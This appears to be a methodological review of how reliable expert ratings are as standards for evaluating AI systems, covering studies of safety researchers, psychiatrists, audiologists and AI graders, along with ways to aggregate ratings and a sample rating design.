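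### Do the models really do worse than researchers?

Of the 19 models tested on TASTE, Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, matching 60% of the labels. Kimi K3 matched 59%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst, matching 41%.

With 92 pairs, these differences are about as large as luck alone would produce. The 19 scores average 52%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 percentage points. If every model had guessed independently, we would expect an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 5.2 points, and the best of the 19 would typically score about 60%. So the ranking is almost no evidence of which model has better judgement.

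Some evidence suggests that Fable's score was more than luck. The score rose from 48% to 60% when the model reasoned more, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version of the test in which models scored one proposal at a time. It also doesn't seem to depend on whose opinion sets the labels. On the 79 pairs where a majority of the researchers outside the original discussion preferred one proposal, the published breakdown implies that Fable agreed with that majority also about 60% of the time.

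Scores varied as much with the instructions as with the choice of model. In the main test, models had to predict one particular researcher's score. When Baig and colleagues asked for the models' own judgements instead, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% and overtook Fable, which stayed at 60%. Kimi K3 reached 66% when it could first read examples of the researchers' earlier ratings. Each score has a margin of about ten points, so these changes may be noise too, but 60% was the top score only in the main test's set-up.

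The gap between 60% and 77% is also uncertain. On the 52 pairs without the four most common proposals, Fable scored 62% and the researchers 70%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers, unlike the models, had also discussed the proposals with a colleague. A model could also score higher than 77%. If two equally good researchers who make independent errors agree 77% of the time, a perfect model would score about 87%.

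Some of the models' disagreement with the researchers may come from different priorities. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more feasible and more novel. The models' own preferences correlated strongly with their ratings of importance (0.56 to 0.83), but the researchers' labels barely did (0.07 to 0.23). The labels correlated better with the models' ratings of novelty (0.36 to 0.51), which had almost no relation to the models' own preferences. In lens-model terms, the AI models could detect a cue that mattered to the researchers but gave it almost no weight. TASTE counts the models as wrong whether the researchers are right to prize novelty or are just bored by sound but familiar ideas.

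An evaluation can avoid this problem if it can score results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models and 24 human experts chose and interpreted experiments on eight AI research problems, based on how much computing a researcher needed to reach a given score. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

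TasteVal's finding that a model beat the experts is compatible with TASTE's finding that models trail researchers. Opus 5.5 is newer than any model tested in TASTE, and improving an experiment after seeing its results is a different skill from judging a proposal before anyone has tried it. But only the TASTE finding depends on experts' opinions.

### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Experts can disagree even after training on detailed instructions. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI models' answers to invented messages about suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and other problems. They first spent 90 minutes going through the scales and discussing practice ratings, then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors without knowing which model had written it.

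| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 |

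A single psychiatrist's ratings had an intraclass correlation below 0.40 on every factor, which a common scale classes as "poor". The average of three psychiatrists' ratings was no better than "fair". Some of this disagreement is to be expected in psychiatry. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials in which agreement (kappa) between clinicians who diagnosed the same patients ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the disorder.

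The lowest figure, 0.087 before rounding, is for whether an answer made the limits of an AI model clear. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 on this factor to 332 of the 360 answers, while psychiatrist A used 3, 4 and 5. The two were applying different rules. In interviews afterwards, C explained that an answer deserved a high score only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

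C's ratings on this factor, like Dan the forester's tree heights, would probably look very consistent if C repeated them, but they hardly distinguish between answers.

Krippendorff's alpha for the same factor was −0.20. Jafari and colleagues conclude from this that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others tended to score low, but alpha can't show that. If one psychiatrist gave every answer a 4 and another gave every answer a 2, alpha would be about −1, although neither had scored any answer higher than another. The ICC was slightly above zero, which suggests that the three psychiatrists' scores tended very weakly to rise and fall together. Jafari and colleagues also report that when A gave a 4, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases, but this is only slightly above C's overall rate, since C gave a 2 to 92% of all answers.

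The harm ratings are also hard to interpret because the paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor but later treats high scores for severity and likelihood as signs of more harm. C's averages on those two factors were 4.73 and 4.78, so C thought nearly all the answers were either safe or dangerous, and we can't tell which. Averages this close to the end of the scale also leave little room for scores to vary between answers, which lowers the ICC.

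Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed most about the most dangerous subjects. Scores for answers that might support suicidal thoughts were on average 0.60 points from the three psychiatrists' mean, compared with 0.46 for answers about ADHD. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26), but it is small on a five-point scale. The psychiatrists disagreed about as much over answers that might reinforce hallucinations as over those about suicide.

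How much the disagreement matters depends on what the ratings are for. If a company wants to know whether its model makes its limits clear enough, the answer depends almost entirely on which psychiatrist it asks, since A's average was 3.8 and C's was 2.1. Averaging the two gives about 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's standard. If the company only wants to compare two models, C's strictness matters less because it lowers both models' scores. But C's ratings would contribute almost nothing to the comparison on this factor, so the company would in effect be relying on the other two psychiatrists.

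### Differences too large for noise to explain

Some results are large enough to hold even when raters disagree a great deal. Li, Mo and colleagues (2026) compared an AI system with 17 practising audiologists (hearing specialists) in *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*. The system and the audiologists consulted the same simulated patients, played by another AI system, in 58 cases in Chinese or English. Four other audiologists rated the transcripts without knowing who had conducted the consultation. Each transcript received scores from two of them on 21 items covering history-taking, communication, and diagnosis and treatment.

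The AI audiologist averaged 4.30 on a five-point scale and the humans 2.96, and the AI scored higher in all 58 cases. Random errors by the raters could not plausibly produce this result. If a single overall rating were typically off by a full point, averaging two ratings would reduce the error to about 0.7 points. The difference between the two consultations in a case would then have an error of about one point, and the average difference over 58 cases would have an error of 0.13. The actual difference was 1.35, about ten times as large.

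The calculation assumes that the raters' errors were independent, so it doesn't rule out errors that all favour the AI. Li and colleagues developed the system on 73 training cases. They repeatedly scored it on the same 21 items that the raters later used, and turned what they learned into 19 rules for it to follow. An audiologist who skips a written plan because the patient seems to understand will score lower on that point than a system that has learned to provide one every time.

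The scores partly fit this concern. The AI's largest advantage on any item, 1.92 points, was for enabling patients to manage their condition and giving them a written plan. Its advantage was smaller on seven yes-or-no safety items. It met an average of 6.46 of the seven, and the humans met 5.39. The AI and the humans did not clearly differ on one of these items, avoiding made-up information.

But the system's advantage went beyond presentation. It also scored 1.28 points higher on diagnosis and treatment, and raters agreed that it had failed to refer a patient onwards appropriately in one case, compared with 17 for the human audiologists. The study is strong evidence that the AI did better on this rubric with simulated patients. More raters would add little to that evidence, and it would be more informative to test the system with real patients or a rubric that its developers had never seen.

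### Does anyone rate a case twice?

None of these three evaluations measured whether an expert would give the same rating to the same case again. The psychiatrists rated each answer once, and each audiologist scored a given transcript once. The safety researchers in TASTE scored proposals twice but discussed them in between, so a changed score could come from noticing a misreading, giving in to a persuasive colleague, or momentary error.

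Repeated ratings seem to be rare in AI development more generally. Jafari and colleagues cite a review of major papers on training AI models with human feedback, most of which did not report how much raters agreed with each other. A developer who has not measured agreement between raters is unlikely to have measured each rater's consistency.

As in a one-round noise audit, the 53% agreement in TASTE could therefore reflect momentary error or firm but conflicting opinions. The difference matters because the main version of TASTE asks models to predict one particular researcher's score. If the disagreement was mostly momentary error, a model would have little to predict. If the opinions were firm, a model could in principle learn each researcher's taste separately.

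When models read the researchers' earlier ratings, some improved and others did not, so the experiment doesn't settle how reliable the ratings are. In their explanations, models often relied on simple rules about a researcher, for example that the person marks down projects built on artificial data. Such rules can help only if the researcher applies them again in other ratings.

The study of psychiatrists also lacks repeat ratings. Jafari and colleagues argue that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical philosophies rather than measurement error. The interviews and the differences between the psychiatrists' average ratings support this well on boundaries, but they can't show how much of the remaining disagreement would recur if the psychiatrists rated the same answers again. Repeating even a few dozen answers under new labels would have given a rough estimate for the three psychiatrists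 as a group.

### AI graders

Developers can test an AI grader's consistency far more easily than a person's, because it does not remember its earlier answers unless someone shows them to it. When Baig and colleagues gave the models in TASTE the same pair of proposals again in the same order, the probabilities from the four newest Claude models changed by 3 to 5 percentage points on average, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's changed by 19.

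Swapping the order of the two proposals often changed a grader's answers more than repeating the pair in the same order. For GPT-5.6-terra, the average change was 11 points after a swap and 8 after a repeat. A test that only repeated the pairs in their original order would miss this effect, because a grader that always favours the first proposal can give the same answers every time.

Models that were less sensitive to order tended to match the researchers' labels more often (the correlation between sensitivity and accuracy was −0.46). The trend was similar but weaker for models that answered more consistently when a question was repeated unchanged. This is weak evidence that steadier AI graders are better. With only 19 models, the 95% interval for the first correlation barely excludes zero, and luck could explain most of the differences in accuracy. Opus 5 was among the steadiest models,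 but it matched the labels only 51% of the time in the main test.

The models also shared a bias that repeating the test would not have revealed. Both researchers and models were instructed to judge the quality of a proposal, not how well it answered the question. The models often didn't follow this instruction when two proposals answered the same question. For five leading models, 42% of their explanations in these cases relied mainly on how well the proposals answered the question, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions.

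On the 18 pairs that shared a question, the 19 models matched the labels only 33% of the time on average, well below the 50% expected from guessing. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, which was one paragraph of the input, the average rose to 47%. Both figures are rough because there were only 18 pairs, but the models' errors clearly tended in the same direction, so averaging repeated runs would not have corrected them.

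## How can expert ratings be made a better standard?

Averaging ratings from several experts is usually the most effective way to improve reliability. But it doesn't correct mistakes that all the experts share, and the other common remedies seldom do. The table lists the kind of error each remedy reduces.

| Remedy | Momentary error | Lasting differences between raters | Shared bias | Main cost |
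|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average several raters | Falls | Fall | Unchanged | More raters |
| Average one rater's repeated answers | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged | More ratings, with a delay between them |
| Discussion or clearer instructions | May fall | Usually fall | May fall or rise | Time, and less independent ratings |
| Use the more confident answer | Usually falls | May fall | May rise | Raters must report their confidence |
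| Drop inconsistent raters | Falls | May rise | Unchanged | Hidden repeats, and fewer raters |

### Averaging several experts

The average rating of three judges can be more reliable than the rating of one judge who is more reliable than any of them. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if three judges each have a reliability of 0.50, their average has a reliability of 0.75, which is higher than that of a single judge at 0.70.

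This works only if the three judges measure the same thing, so the formula should use the agreement between judges rather than each judge's own consistency. For wine judges, the agreement is 0.34 and the consistency is 0.50. Using 0.34, the average of three judges has a reliability of only 0.61 as a measure of the quality they agree on.

A panel can be much more consistent than its members. When one panel of wine judges tasted the same wines again, the members' new scores correlated with their old ones at 0.53 on average, but the panel's mean scores correlated at 0.90. Averaging the scores of eight judges with the same taste and independent errors would be enough to produce this rise. The panel would probably rank the wines in a similar order if it tasted them again, but that order could still be wrong.

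Voting has a similar effect on yes-or-no decisions. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2021), in *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy*, drew experts at random from existing studies and combined their independent answers by majority vote. The table shows the average difference in sensitivity, which in the medical studies is the share of cancers detected.

| | Between two experts | Between two panels of five |
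|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 13 points | 6 points |
| Skin cancer | 13 points | 6 points |
| Fingerprints | 17 points | 10 points |

The panels were also more accurate on average than individual experts at identifying both positive and negative cases. With a panel, a patient's diagnosis would depend less on who read the scan and would more often be right.

However, panels can agree more without being more accurate. If experts are right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, two experts disagree on 38% of cases, while two panels of five that decide by majority vote disagree on 19%. If experts are right only 25% of the time, the disagreement rates are the same, but voting lowers accuracy from 25% to 10%. Kurvers and colleagues warn that people may then trust the wrong majority decision more because it is so predictable.

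### What averaging leaves behind

Averaging more judgements does not remove a bias that the judges share. At the end of 2013, 2014 and 2015, a Dutch casino chain invited visitors to guess how many objects were in a plastic container shaped like a champagne glass. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analysed the 1.2 million guesses. In 2015 the container held 22,186 casino chips. The geometric mean of more than 400,000 guesses, an average that gives less weight to enormous ones, was 41,278, or 86% too high. Another 400,000 guesses from similar people would hardly have changed that average.

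We can see why by dividing each person's error into a bias that everyone shares, a lasting personal bias and a momentary error. If the last two are independent between people,

expected squared error of the average = shared bias² + (variance of personal bias + variance of momentary error) / number of people

More people shrink only the second term. If experts overrate long answers from AI systems, a larger panel will overrate them more predictably.

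Averaging probabilities can also increase bias and lose information. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, applied their bias, information and noise model to averages of forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. Simple averaging helped almost entirely by reducing noise. For untrained people who worked alone, the noise reduction improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07, but the average was also more biased and less informed than a typical individual, which worsened the score by about 0.02.

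The extra bias arises because probabilities cannot go below 0% or above 100%. When the evidence supports 95%, a noisy forecaster's estimate can be far too low but only slightly too high, so the average moves towards 50%. Information is lost because averaging treats all disagreement as noise, even when one forecaster knows something that the others don't.

Satopää and colleagues largely avoided the extra bias by converting each probability to a position on the bell curve, averaging the positions and converting the result back. Forecasts of 60% and 99% then average to 90% instead of 79.5%. But the method does not remove any bias the forecasters already had.

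### Asking the same person again

Asking the same person for a second guess also helps. Vul and Pashler asked people eight general knowledge questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later asked for a second, different guess. The table shows the mean squared errors reported in *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014).

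| Second guess | Error of first guess | Error of second guess | Error of their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Three weeks later | 542 | 610 | 447 |

The second guesses were worse than the first, so people had not simply looked up the answers. But the average of the two guesses had 8% less error than the first guess in the immediate group and 18% less in the delayed group. Steegen and colleagues published their plan in advance, repeated the experiment with students, and found that averaging helped in both conditions.

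Asking a second person usually helps much more than asking the same person again. According to van Dolder and van den Assem, even an unlimited number of guesses from one casino visitor would be, on average, about as accurate as the average of single guesses from 1.6 to 2.1 people. Part of this benefit came from learning, since later guesses tended to be better. Without learning, the figure falls to about 1.5 people.

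The figure is low because personal bias had about twice the variance of momentary error among the casino visitors. Leaving aside shared bias, if momentary error has a variance of 1 and personal bias a variance of 2, one guess has a variance of 3. Averaging more guesses from the same person can't reduce it below 2, but averaging one guess each from two people reduces it to 1.5.

Repeated ratings by one expert help more when the expert's errors are mostly momentary. In the rough split for wine scores, personal taste accounts for 16% of the variation and momentary error for 50%. On those figures, many tastings by one judge would be about as useful as one tasting each by four judges (1 + 50/16). A second judge's tasting is still at least as useful as a second tasting by the first judge, if the two are equally skilled.

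Longer delays seem to make second guesses more useful. Averaging the casino visitors' two guesses reduced their squared error by 16% to 18% when they made both at the same time, and by about 30% when the guesses were more than five weeks apart. Visitors chose when to guess, so the delay may not fully explain the difference.

It may also help to hide the repetition from the experts. Chicago Booth's *The Hazards of Second-Guessing* describes research by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons suggesting that making second-guessing more explicit can cancel its benefit.

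### Discussion and clearer instructions

Discussion can improve every individual's answer and still make the group's average worse. Suppose two experts estimate a quantity whose true value is 100.

| | First expert | Second expert | Average | Average squared error of the two experts | Squared error of their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 80 | 110 | 95 | 250 | 25 |
| After discussion | 90 | 92 | 91 | 82 | 81 |

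After the discussion, both experts are closer to the truth and the gap between them has shrunk from 30 to 2, but their errors no longer cancel out. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) argues that the group improves only if individual errors shrink faster than the differences between people.

Forecasting tournaments provide some of the best evidence because researchers could measure both noise and accuracy. In the Good Judgment Project's randomised comparison, people who could debate their forecasts with a team were less noisy and more accurate than those who worked alone. Satopää and colleagues found that this left less noise for averaging to remove.

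Discussion may help raters who all have the same text less than it helps forecasters, who can share news and evidence with each other. In TASTE, the safety researchers' overall agreement did not rise after discussion, and nobody could check whether their revised scores were more accurate.

Clearer scoring instructions (a rubric) can also raise agreement without any evidence that the ratings are more accurate. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) started with human ratings without explanations. They had a language model write several possible lines of reasoning for each rating, and kept those that led to the same rating the human gave. They then used another model to turn common patterns in this reasoning into more detailed instructions. For short stories, a vague definition of "complexity" became a list of things to look for, such as whether the characters, plot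 and themes fit together.

With the new instructions, AI raters agreed more with each other and with human ratings that the researchers had set aside for testing. But those human ratings came from the same data as the ones used to develop the instructions. If the human raters had mistaken length for complexity, the new instructions could lead every model to make the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues did not test the instructions on human raters.

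Clear instructions are still worth writing, because some disagreement comes from raters answering different questions. The psychiatrists who disagreed about boundaries needed a rule on whether a chatbot must remind users that it is an AI. A rubric can supply that rule without showing that it is the better one for patients.

### Trusting the more confident expert

When two people disagree, the more confident one is more often right, but only on cases that most people get right. *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) paired people who had answered alone and took the more confident person's answer to each question. In the experiments below, participants judged which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, and the figures combine both tasks.

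| Correct answers | More accurate member of the pair | Taking the more confident answer each time |
|---|---|---|
| Kind cases | 82.5% | 85.9% |
| Wicked cases | 26.6% | 19.9% |

Both results fit Koriat's self-consistency model, in which people are more confident when they choose the popular answer, whether or not it is correct. For example, when two people choose between Canberra and Sydney as the capital of Australia, the more confident person is more likely to be wrong, because many people associate Australia with Sydney.

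Taking the more confident answer gains 3.4 points on kind cases and loses 6.7 on wicked ones, so it helps overall if fewer than about a third of cases are wicked. Most sets of ordinary cases probably meet this condition, but a test built from questions that experts or AI systems find difficult may not.

Developers who discard low-confidence labels run a similar risk. The remaining labels may agree more, as they did in TASTE, but the discarded ones may include labels from the few people who recognised a wicked case. It is safer to record confidence and collect more ratings where it is low.

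### Dropping inconsistent raters

Removing the least consistent raters may make labels more accurate, but indirect evidence suggests that the benefit would often be small. Direct tests are hard to find.

In the casino data, eliminating momentary error would still have left about two thirds of the variance in individual error. Selecting perfectly consistent people would therefore have reduced the variance less than averaging two people chosen at random, unless the consistent people also had smaller personal biases.

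Giving more weight to consistent raters can even make the result worse. Suppose Quinn's ratings vary from day to day but he has only a small personal bias, while Rosa repeats herself closely but has strong and mistaken preferences. Their errors are independent and have these variances:

| | Momentary error | Lasting personal error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Rosa | 1 | 9 | 10 |

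If we give Quinn's and Rosa's ratings equal weight, the error variance of the average is 3.75. If we weight them by consistency, Rosa gets 80% of the weight and the variance rises to 6.6, worse than using Quinn alone. Weighting them by true accuracy gives 3.33, only slightly better than equal weights. But if Rosa's lasting error had been as small as Quinn's, weighting by consistency would have improved on equal weights (1.48 compared with 1.75). Weighting by consistency works only when raters differ mainly in momentary error, and hidden repeats cannot show whether they do.

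Past accuracy is a better basis for weights, although measuring it takes a lot of data. Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, developed a test of whether weighting will reliably beat a simple average and applied it to professional forecasters surveyed by the European Central Bank. The statistically optimal weights became trustworthy only with about 32 scored forecasts per person for inflation, and usually 48 for unemployment. With fewer, errors in the weights could exceed the benefit of weighting.

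Hidden repeats are more useful for finding raters whose answers are close to random. Even then, the organisers should first check whether the rater misunderstood the instructions or was rushing. A rater who is merely less consistent than the others may still add useful information to the average.

### Keeping the disagreement

Some disagreement between experts is worth keeping in the standard, and averaging their ratings can hide it. An answer that half the experts rate 1 and half rate 5 has the same average as one they all rate 3. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that variation between human labels isn't necessarily noise to be removed, and it uses the whole distribution of human answers as its standard.

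*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) proposes an "Opposition Index" to measure how far raters take opposite sides. It also suggests collecting more ratings for cases likely to divide people and fewer for clear ones. But the models it tested often underestimated opposition on the most divisive cases, so a developer who relied on their predictions could collect too few ratings for those cases.

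Users who treat unclear cases differently, as Guerdan and colleagues recommend, need the individual ratings, even when a decision must have one answer, such as whether to operate on a patient. One user might act when three of ten raters call a comment toxic, and another only when eight do. Neither can apply that rule with only the majority label. Users should choose their rule before they see how it affects the systems' scores.

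Experts may rate the same item differently because they hold different defensible views or because of momentary error, and the spread of ratings alone does not show which. Having each expert rate some items twice without being told can distinguish these causes, although an expert who repeats a rating may still be wrong.

### A design for 200 AI outputs

Suppose a team wants to compare two AI systems on 100 tasks, which gives 200 outputs, and can afford 1,000 expert ratings. It could recruit eight experts and divide the work like this:

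| | Outputs | Ratings | Total ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with a known outcome | 40 | All eight experts rate each one | 320 |
| Other outputs | 160 | Three experts rate each one | 480 |
| Hidden repeats | 25 for each expert | The same expert rates each one again | 200 |
| Total | | | 1,000 |

Each expert gives 125 ratings. The same experts should rate both systems' answers to a task, so that a strict expert lowers both scores, and they should not know which system wrote which answer. Before the main ratings begin, the experts should discuss the rubric using practice outputs that are not among the 200. They should then work alone.

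The team should choose the hidden repeats at random, remove identifying details and mix them with new outputs several weeks later. With 200 repeats, the team could estimate the experts' typical within-judge standard deviation to within about 10%. With 25 repeats for one expert, the uncertainty range for that person's standard deviation would run from about 22% below the estimate to 38% above it. That is precise enough to identify a very erratic expert, but not to rank all eight. The team should not count the repeated ratings twice in the systems' scores.

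Only the 40 outputs with known outcomes can reveal bias that the experts in this design share. They might include programs that the team can run against hidden tests, or forecasts of events that have since happened. The outcomes must not come from another panel of experts. Some of these outputs should be polished but wrong, and others plain but right, to test whether the experts reward presentation.

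If an expert judges 32 of the 40 outputs correctly, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 65% to 90%. The team should therefore weight the experts equally at first, and adopt other weights only if those also do better on known outcomes that the team did not use to set them. If the whole panel rates the failures as highly as the successes, the team should not present the panel's ratings as a measure of quality. Good results on these 40 outputs are reassuring but not conclusive, because experts who can recognise working code may be poor judges of advice.

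Three ratings per output are enough only if the experts agree reasonably well. If their ratings correlate at only 0.20, as the psychiatrists' ratings of empathy did, the team would need 12 ratings per output to reach a reliability of 0.75. With only three, it could still compare the systems' averages but should not rely on the scores of individual outputs.

Divisive subjects may also need more ratings. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for raters' habits across cases raised the best number of raters per case from 9 to 20 for a set of toxicity ratings, and from 40 to 100 for another dataset.

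Adding outputs would improve the comparison of the systems' averages more than adding raters would. With a correlation of 0.50 between experts, the design has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.32 standard deviations between the systems. Perfect raters would lower that detectable difference only to 0.28. If the team could produce 600 outputs and rate each once, the standard errors of the averages would be about 29% smaller than with 200 outputs rated three times each. But the team would then learn little about how much the experts agree or which outputs are good.

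The team should publish every individual rating with an anonymous code for the expert, along with the rubric and the rule for combining ratings. It should also report agreement between single experts, the reliability of the averages, the results of the hidden repeats and the panel's performance on cases with known outcomes. Other researchers could then combine the ratings differently or check whether one unusual expert decided the result.

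*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) is a good example of such openness. A professional team and a non-expert labelled the same 90 items, with a kappa of only 0.17. The researchers still released both sets of human labels, the AI models' labels, and the agreement between every pair of raters. They had paid the professional team a fixed fee and publicly promised that nobody would change a label to improve its agreement with a model.
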